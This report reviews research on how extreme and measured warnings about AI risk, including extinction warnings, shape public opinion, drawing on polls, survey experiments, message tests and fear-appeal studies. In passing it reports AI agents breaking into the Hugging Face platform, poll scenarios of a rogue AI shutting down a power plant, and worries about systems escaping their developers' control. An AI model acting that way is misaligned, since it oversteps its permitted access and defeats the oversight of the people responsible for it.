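# How Extreme and Measured Warnings Affect Public Opinion on AI Risk

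## What makes a risk message extreme, and what counts as moving opinion

Researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned the public for several years that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. Some mean existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Others mean nearer harms, such as AI-assisted hacking or lost jobs. Much of the public has no firm view, and the people who issue the warnings disagree about how to persuade it. An advocate with two minutes on the radio could say that AI will kill everyone and that governments must ban it, or could admit that nobody knows how large the danger is and ask for inspections.

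In 2025, a reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten described two camps in the debate over AI risk. The incrementalists, among whom he counts himself, put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%. They want honest and transparent companies and more research into AI systems' goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable, and the reviewer guesses that its people put the chance of extinction at 95 to 99%. Both camps say what they believe, and each also thinks its own message is better public relations. The incrementalists expect caution to preserve their access to universities, industry and government, while MIRI expects a public tired of hedged language to respond better to an unhedged case. Both could be right, because they are trying to reach different audiences.

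Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports the same disagreement at a picnic in October 2026, in a San Francisco park between the offices of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, saw plenty of reasons to slow down "without even talking about the end of the world", and pointed to recent hacking incidents. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, wanted a complete stop, arguing that a superhuman system would have to break out only once. He and Gunasekaran differ on how bad the outcome is, how sure they are of it, and what they want done, so calling his message the more extreme one combines three differences.

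### Five ways to be extreme

A warning can go far in the severity of the harm, the certainty claimed, the emotional tone, the policy demanded or the tactics used.

The best-known example of severity is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent scientists in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is extreme only in its severity, since no outcome is worse than extinction. It gives no probability or date and calls for no particular law. The organisers explained in a preamble that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about, and that they wanted to open up the discussion and publicise how many experts shared the concern.

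*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leading figures, is an example of extreme certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like present techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The harm is the same as in the Statement, but the word "will" adds certainty. The claim is conditional, and a listener who misses the "if" hears a much bleaker message. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built such a machine yet.

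A message can be extreme in tone but moderate in what it demands. In July 2026 about 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with signs such as "AI is a weapon of mass destruction", and chanted expletives against two chief executives. Yet Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the organisers made only one formal demand, that each major company commit to pausing its most advanced development if every other major company credibly does the same. A company could agree to this without having to pause immediately.

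A message can also make a very large demand in measured language. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The organisers list extinction last among their concerns, after others such as economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties, and qualify it with the word "potential". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory, which suggests that a far-reaching demand can draw support from more than one part of the political spectrum.

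Tactics are what advocates do to be heard. In February 2025, members of the group StopAI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that a retired teacher, Wynd Kaufman, refused to leave and later went to jail for it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on Callender, the organiser from the picnic, on 2 December 2026, the tenth day of his hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. Pho also describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. Many people who believe in the worst outcome will sign a letter but do nothing more drastic.

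Suppose a researcher shows one group a page of Yudkowsky and Soares and another group a calm article in favour of safety testing, and the first group ends up more worried. The two texts differ in severity, certainty, tone and demand, so the researcher cannot tell which of these differences caused the extra worry.

### Extreme and inflated

The statement "There is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction" is extreme in severity but measured in certainty, since it implies a 95% chance that this will not happen. The 5% figure was the median answer of 1,321 AI researchers to one question in a 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

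A claim is inflated if it is stronger than the speaker's own belief or evidence supports, so nobody can identify an inflated claim from its wording alone. As a report of belief, "Everyone will die" is barely inflated if the speaker is 97% sure of it, but grossly inflated if the speaker privately thinks the chance is 10%. Understatement can misreport a belief about as badly, as when someone who is 97% sure tells an audience that there is "some risk."

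Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be accused of exaggerating and deny it outright: "We are not exaggerating for effect." Their denial, if true, shows that they believe their warning, but not that the evidence supports it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes the same distinction, saying that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear AI could wipe humanity out but that the percentages they give are guesswork. If they are, a sincere estimate of "10%" goes beyond the evidence, and so does a sincere "one in a million", though people who make this criticism seldom pursue that point.

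One recent example is Jacob Coxon's warning, when he left Anthropic in September 2026, that AI could kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that Coxon "is exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*). Marcus objected to the timeline, but he called Coxon's description of the laboratories plausible and did not accuse him of insincerity.

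The Statement's signatories did face a charge of that kind. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the signatories thought that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. This reasoning is shaky, because the Statement gives no date and a company head may sincerely fear the technology while expecting rivals to build it regardless. But it may still describe how listeners judge a speaker, since people do look at conduct when they decide whether to believe a warning.

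### Why a small chance can justify a public warning

Some critics object to any discussion of existential risk from AI, however carefully the speaker hedges. The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called stories about existential risk fearmongering, and suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by drawing investment and weakening the case for regulation.

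In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He reasons from which mistake would do more harm. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack cases who turn out to be fine, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. With extinction, the worse mistake is to dismiss a true warning, so Price argues that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to drop the subject.

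Price uses commercial aviation to set a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Aviation has about three serious accidents a year over some 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. A risk estimate of 5% is 500,000 times higher. For a population of eight billion, the aviation rate works out at 800 expected deaths and the 5% estimate at 400 million. The comparison is loose, since one figure is per flight and the other covers the whole future of a technology, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the comparison were off by a wide margin.

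Price considers two objections. One is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and that expert judgement is often all there is when a decision cannot wait. The other, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand action by naming a big enough disaster. Price grants this in general but replies that experts give AI disaster probabilities that are far from tiny.

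The Astral Codex Ten reviewer, who shares the worry about AI, raises a harder version of that second objection. People have also sounded alarms over falling sperm counts, dying insects and overpopulation, and in each case a layperson would struggle to be more than 90% sure that the alarm is false. Acting on every such warning would have meant overturning society dozens of times, and the overpopulation scare did lead governments to sterilise millions of people by force. Price's rule still helps decide which warnings deserve a hearing, but it does not settle how much to do about them or justify saying "will" where the evidence supports "might". It also does not answer the *Nature* editors' worry that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms, which is a claim about audiences that has to be checked with data.

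### Four things a message can change

A warning can raise perceived risk, meaning how likely or serious people judge a harm to be, without changing their policy support, the issue's salience or their actions. An advocate who measured only perceived risk could therefore overstate the warning's effect. For example, a nurse who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% might hear on the radio that AI researchers put it at 5%, and adopt their figure. Her policy support would not change if she still opposed a ban because she thought other countries would ignore it. If she still named hospital staffing and rent when a pollster asked which issues mattered most to her, the salience of AI risk, meaning its rank among other issues, would not change either. She might also take no new action, joining no group, writing to nobody and voting as before.

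Conversely, Gunasekaran's argument from hacking incidents might persuade someone to support regulation even if they never think about extinction.

Survey questions easily blur these distinctions. Several pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the sentence in the Statement on AI Risk. A "yes" is weak evidence of salience, because a respondent can agree that a dozen things should be global priorities. To measure salience, pollsters have to ask people to rank AI against something else they care about.

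Actions are easier to count than opinions, but harder to interpret. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reports, citing the Guardian, that volunteer sign-ups at the campaign group PauseAI jumped to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. But sign-ups had already doubled after an earlier news story, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and nobody knows how many people would have joined that week without Coxon's warning. People who volunteer within days of a headline may also have been half-convinced beforehand, so they are a poor guide to how undecided people respond.

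### Who the undecided are

In this report, the undecided are people who have no firm view on AI risk and whose answers can shift with new information. Researchers use several methods to identify them, and these methods do not pick out the same people.

The simplest way to distinguish people with a neutral opinion from people with no opinion is to give them separate answer options. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public on whether AI could have experiences, offered both "neither support nor oppose" and "I don't know". The first fits someone who has weighed both sides and landed in the middle, while the second fits someone who has never considered the question and is probably easier to move. A survey with only one of these options mixes the two groups.

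Another way is to ask how sure people are. Kestin and Soares asked respondents to rate their confidence in their own risk estimate, from a pure guess up to a "firm, unchangeable view", and to say how much they had heard about the arguments. Familiarity was a poor stand-in for firmness. In the sample, 47% had heard a great deal or called themselves experts, but before the event only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimate. By their own account, then, many people who know the debate well are still open to persuasion.

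### What polls, before-and-after surveys and experiments can prove

A poll with a good sample shows how many people in a population give a certain answer to a certain wording at one time, but it cannot show why they give it. A second poll a year later can reveal a change, but by then people will have seen new AI products, news of accidents and warnings of every kind, and the pollster can't attribute the change to any one of them.

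In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed audience members before and after a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

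The answers changed over a single evening, so other news is unlikely to explain the shift, but the cause is still uncertain. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, as the two researchers acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its starting estimates were ten times the AI researchers' median. The talk also covered severity, certainty and many arguments together, so even if it did change opinions, it would be hard to tell which part of the message was responsible. The survey had no questions on policy support or action.

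A survey experiment tests whether a message causes a change in opinion. The researcher randomly assigns people to read different messages, or no message, and then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The estimated effect of the message is the difference between the groups' average answers. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, a gap of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. To isolate one dimension of extremity, the researcher changes only that dimension of the text, for instance by swapping "will" for "might".

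To learn about undecided people in particular, researchers also have to identify them before anyone reads the message, since a persuasive text can change who calls themselves undecided. (At Harvard, the question about prior familiarity came only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known.) Experiments are also artificial. Participants read a text because someone asked them to, with no opponent to answer it, and usually give their opinions minutes later. Any difference in opinion may be gone in a month, and researchers can only find out by asking again.

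## How extinction warnings compare with warnings of nearer harms

Some critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. An advocate who gets two minutes on the radio and talks only about extinction, for example, has no time left for lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. Other critics, including campaigners who fear extinction themselves, say that such warnings fail to move people. Researchers have tested parts of both claims.

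### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from the 2023 *Nature* editorial and similar pieces, so that a reader can check each step. It starts from four effects that discussion of existential risk supposedly has:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public discussion of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
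- AI companies frame the public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislation at possible future systems.

The remaining premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of this. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also deny that attention is fixed, since someone who starts worrying about AI for one reason may look harder at its other effects. They concede some trade-offs, such as a regulator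 concerned with bias making companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing about a system that escapes control.

Their case is reasonable but incomplete. The California bills show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but nobody knows how many more such bills would have passed without that talk. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

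The popular form of the argument usually also includes the claim that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about biased software or lost jobs. Unlike the four effects, this claim is about what ordinary people believe, and a survey experiment can test it.

### What extinction headlines did

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced each sample for gender and ideology.

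The researchers took real news headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. One group read five items about existential risk, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

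Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many, three or four would have P values below the usual cutoff of 0.05 by luck even if headlines had no effect, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. A low P value means that luck alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines.

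| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
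| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

So the headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one point on the five-point scale and nobody else moving. The ten-point version gave weaker support, because the rise was about half as large relative to the length of the scale and was no longer significant after the adjustment. The capability question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the February experiment and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

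If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes for those harms should be negative, but only one is. In May, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. That result only just misses the significance cutoff after adjustment, so it deserves some weight. The larger June experiment found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the June data. A simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points. Any distraction effect of this kind is probably small.

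In June, participants thought AI was much less able to cause existential catastrophes than immediate harms, and they rated the catastrophes as much less likely. The order was the same among those who had just read about extinction. Yet participants rated the *impact* of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. This is odd, because someone who takes the end of humanity literally can hardly think it matters about as much as misinformation. Perhaps many participants gave everything a high score, or perhaps they did not take the catastrophe literally.

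These experiments therefore count against the claim about ordinary people's concern, but they do not test the claims about investment, executives or legislation. People can become more concerned about both kinds of harm at once, whereas a foundation's money or a regulator's staff time spent on one is not available for the other. Finding out whether extinction warnings divert money or officials' time from present harms would require studying budgets and agendas over several years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

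The results also cover only perceived risk. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition, but their article analyses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show which warnings would help an advocate collect signatures.

### Six themes in competition

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked more directly which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and they want a public movement for AI regulation. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages they had written. The messages were of similar length, with three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction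 and existential risk.

People who rate messages one by one tend to give them all high marks. To avoid this, the team used best-worst choice, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents answered nearly 16,000 questions in total, and each person saw each message about three times.

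In an invented example of the scoring, ten people see the same four messages, and each picks a best and a worst. The simplest score for a message is its number of "best" picks minus its number of "worst" picks, divided by the number of times people saw it.

| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
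| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children scored nearly as high, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. The three messages about children scored about alike, which suggests that the theme works however it is worded. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

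Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower the theme's average. A mental health message about a chatbot therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero. Better-written messages might likewise have raised the extinction theme's average, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages. Public concern about AI has also risen since October 2025.

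The top score for jobs may also overstate how much political action the message would prompt. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought that retraining was their own responsibility. Someone could find the jobs message the most compelling of the four and respond by enrolling in a course instead of writing to Congress. Survey respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they followed through.

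### How the last-placed message can still persuade

A MaxDiff score compares a message with the other messages tested. The test does not include a no-message option, so an advocate cannot use the score to judge whether a message is better than saying nothing.

Suppose that 20% of people would sign a petition without hearing any message, and that 32% sign after the jobs message, 29% after the children's message, 26% after the weapons message and 25% after the extinction message. The extinction message ranks last but still raises the share who sign by 5 percentage points. Suppose instead that the four figures are 20, 18, 14 and 12%. The ranking is the same, but three of the messages now lower the share who sign, the extinction message most of all. A low rank therefore doesn't prove that a message does harm. Nor does a negative score, because the scores in the example always add up to zero,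 so a message can score below zero even when it raises the share who sign.

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised one kind of perceived risk compared with a control group that read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction messages did worse than messages about jobs and children. These findings can both be true, and which matters more depends on the advocate's situation. Someone planning a campaign can choose the theme, so the ranking of messages matters to them. A researcher whom a journalist has already asked about extinction mostly needs to know whether an honest answer is better than declining to comment, so the comparison with a control group is more relevant.

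Two weaker studies also suggest that extinction warnings can persuade people who hear them at some length. Kestin and Soares report that at the Harvard event on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, attendees who had heard only a little about the subject raised their risk estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. In a small pilot, Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterward, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much an article has changed them, and some tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Still, people in both studies spent several minutes with the argument, whereas a MaxDiff respondent sees one sentence among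 four.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages do poorly, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. They are also campaigners, who accept that AI could cause human extinction and hope that public pressure over nearer harms will produce rules that also guard against it. They don't seem to want to downplay extinction risk, but their strategy looks better if talking about it directly fails.

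Avoiding thoughts of death may affect how some people respond, but it does not explain the ranking well. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people reduce by minimising or rejecting whatever reminded them. The team infers that most of the public will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better. In the team's own data, searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of teenagers who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, and far exceeded searches for "AI extinction". A stranger's death may be less threatening than one's own, which could explain the searches, but it hardly explains the response to messages about nuclear or biological weapons. If readers generally rejected reminders of their own death, Hoes and Gilardi's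 headlines should also have done little to raise estimates of what AI could do.

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which persists even among those who are well educated and know about the bias. Someone who cannot picture AI improving itself faster and faster will find a near-term catastrophe unrealistic. But forecasts of mass unemployment often depend on rapid progress too, and the jobs theme still came first. Telling people that the danger is near also seems to do little to raise their concern. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2060. They may not have believed the dates, so the experiment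 does not rule out the bias.

The best-supported explanation is that extinction by AI is unconnected to anything in a listener's own life. This explanation draws on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend the effect from memory to persuasion. They use it to address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They think the film worked because many people then alive remembered bombed cities.

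In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this extension. They built an AI system that helps people write a short story about how a future event might affect their own lives. In one experiment, on science funding, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Other groups read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

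The personalised stories made the risk feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Their effect on policy views was less consistent. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story and by 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. Views on funding shifted more among people who knew little about the subject, and hardly moved among better-informed people. This is encouraging for anyone addressing an undecided audience, since few of the participants can have lived through a satellite attack. But Ashkinaze and colleagues did not study AI risk, and a personal story is much harder to write about human extinction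 than about a satellite failure, because the person in it would not survive to experience the aftermath.

People can also worry about AI without feeling personally threatened. When Clearer Thinking asked participants about AI's effects on their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% one of the two highest. They were more concerned about its effects on society. Perhaps a personal stake matters more for acting on a risk than for worrying about it, and the questions in the message test were about action.

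A simpler explanation, which Trippenbach and colleagues mention but do not count among their three, is that many people think AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it unlikely. A person who thinks a disaster won't happen has little reason to sign a petition against it, whatever their attitude to death or doubling. The wording of some warnings may add to the problem. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, on the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, suggests that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threats or because they find the comparison implausible. It adds that the data do not clearly show such a backlash, and that people who reject the comparison may still support action on AI.

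### Severity on its own

Besides being less severe than extinction, job losses are more familiar, may come sooner and seem more likely. To isolate the effect of severity, a researcher would describe the same AI system failing in the same way, in the same year and with the same probability, and change only the damage. One group would read that the failure caused a day-long blackout, another that it killed thousands of people, and a third that it killed everyone. No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared in 2026.

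The nearest substitute is a poll in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which asked American voters in which of five cases an AI company should face major fines or penalties. Only 43% wanted them when an AI gave a student wrong answers, and 58% when it caused a major error in a legal case. Support was 70% when an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% when a rogue system shut down a power plant, and 70% when an AI gave instructions to a terrorist.

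Support for large fines rises with severity up to the death of one person, then levels off. This doesn't prove that extra severity has no effect, because the cases also differ in how much blame the company deserves, and perhaps 30% of voters dislike large fines whatever has happened. The power plant case is a loss-of-control scenario, which people often dismiss as science fiction, yet voters wanted to punish it about as much as the suicide. However, it is concrete and much smaller than extinction. Toscano and Stone's institute campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws, though they say they tried to word the questions neutrally.

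### From present problems to a real incident

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave campaigners a real loss-of-control incident to talk about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to use it. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August.

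The July script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. To make the catastrophe believable, the researchers cited warnings from AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The firm now recommends starting with present problems, followed by the Hugging Face attack, future catastrophe and finally specific regulations.

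This fits the idea that disbelief is the main obstacle to extinction warnings, but it is weak evidence. The Engagious summary names no sponsor and gives neither the number of participants nor any scores, so a reader cannot judge what "sizable" means. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the attack. The August script also changed in other ways. It included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising, which scored much better. The summary describes no group that heard about catastrophe first, so there is no clear comparison for the recommended order. A campaign could reasonably try that order, but the report gives no basis for saying how much any part of it contributes.

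The July groups also supported six specific policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept particular measures, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. If larger studies confirm this, an advocate who fears extinction could win support for some useful safeguards from people who do not share that fear.

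Trippenbach and colleagues are counting on something similar. They argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They recognise that the anger could just as easily lead only to parental controls and content warnings. Those measures might well satisfy parents, but they wouldn't make a system capable of escaping its developers' control any safer.

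## Frightening and hopeful messages

Advocates who decide to talk about extinction still have to choose a tone. The same facts could go into an article about parents who fear for their children or one about engineers making progress on safety. People who prefer the hopeful approach often say that frightened people stop listening and do nothing.

*Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Janis and Feshbach wrote in 1953 that people who hear alarming messages may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker or play down the danger. Health organisations still disagree about such messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

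### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by arousing fear of a harm. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both why fear appeals often succeed and why they sometimes backfire. Earlier theories could explain only the successes.

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that a listener makes in sequence. The listener first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them personally. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest. Witte's example is radon, a gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, largely because they thought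 their own homes were safer than average.

If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out. As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, they try to control the danger by changing their views, making plans and acting. At what Witte calls the critical point, the threat starts to seem greater, and they try instead to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

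Suppose a bus driver hears a radio guest say that AI companies are racing to build machines they cannot control, and that such a machine could kill him and his family within ten years. If he takes this for science fiction, he forgets about it. If he believes it, his reaction depends on the rest of the interview. The guest might add that a bill before Congress would make companies prove to outside inspectors that they can shut their systems down, that the vote is close, and that his senator's office counts phone calls. The driver now has a way to act on his fear, and according to Witte's model, he is likely to call.

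But suppose the guest stops after the warning, or adds that it is probably too late. The driver can then rely only on his earlier beliefs. If he has always thought that politicians ignore people like him, he changes the station and may tell a friend that these experts just want attention.

Efficacy is harder to establish for AI than for most of the dangers Witte discusses. Sunscreen protects whoever puts it on, whatever other people do. The driver's call matters only if thousands of others call too, the bill passes, and companies abroad face similar rules, and he may think any one of these is hopeless. Witte's categories also fit politics awkwardly. She counts angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but an AI campaigner would welcome the driver at a protest.

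On this model, more fear helps up to a point and then does harm. Suppose the driver's sense of efficacy is 6 on a scale of 10. Raising his sense of threat from 3 to 5 makes him more willing to act, but raising it to 8 takes him past the critical point, and he gives up. Someone with a strong enough sense of efficacy never reaches that point. So even on Witte's account, fear paralyses only some listeners, and a speaker can often prevent the paralysis by explaining what to do.

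### What fear appeals do on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with a group that received a less frightening message or no message. The paper averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, measured in standard deviations.

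| Comparison | Samples | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
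| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.29 means that a typical person who received the fear appeal moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect is modest, but the fear appeals moved people in the intended direction rather than paralysing them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no reliable sign that mentioning death weakens a message, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that it does in messages about AI.

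Frightening messages have backfired in individual studies, however. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to promote vaccination. The images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

The comparison of high with moderate fear is the closest test of Witte's critical point. The average difference was almost zero, but the confidence interval includes fair-sized losses and gains, so the critical point may still exist. Advocates have no good evidence that making an already frightening message more frightening would help.

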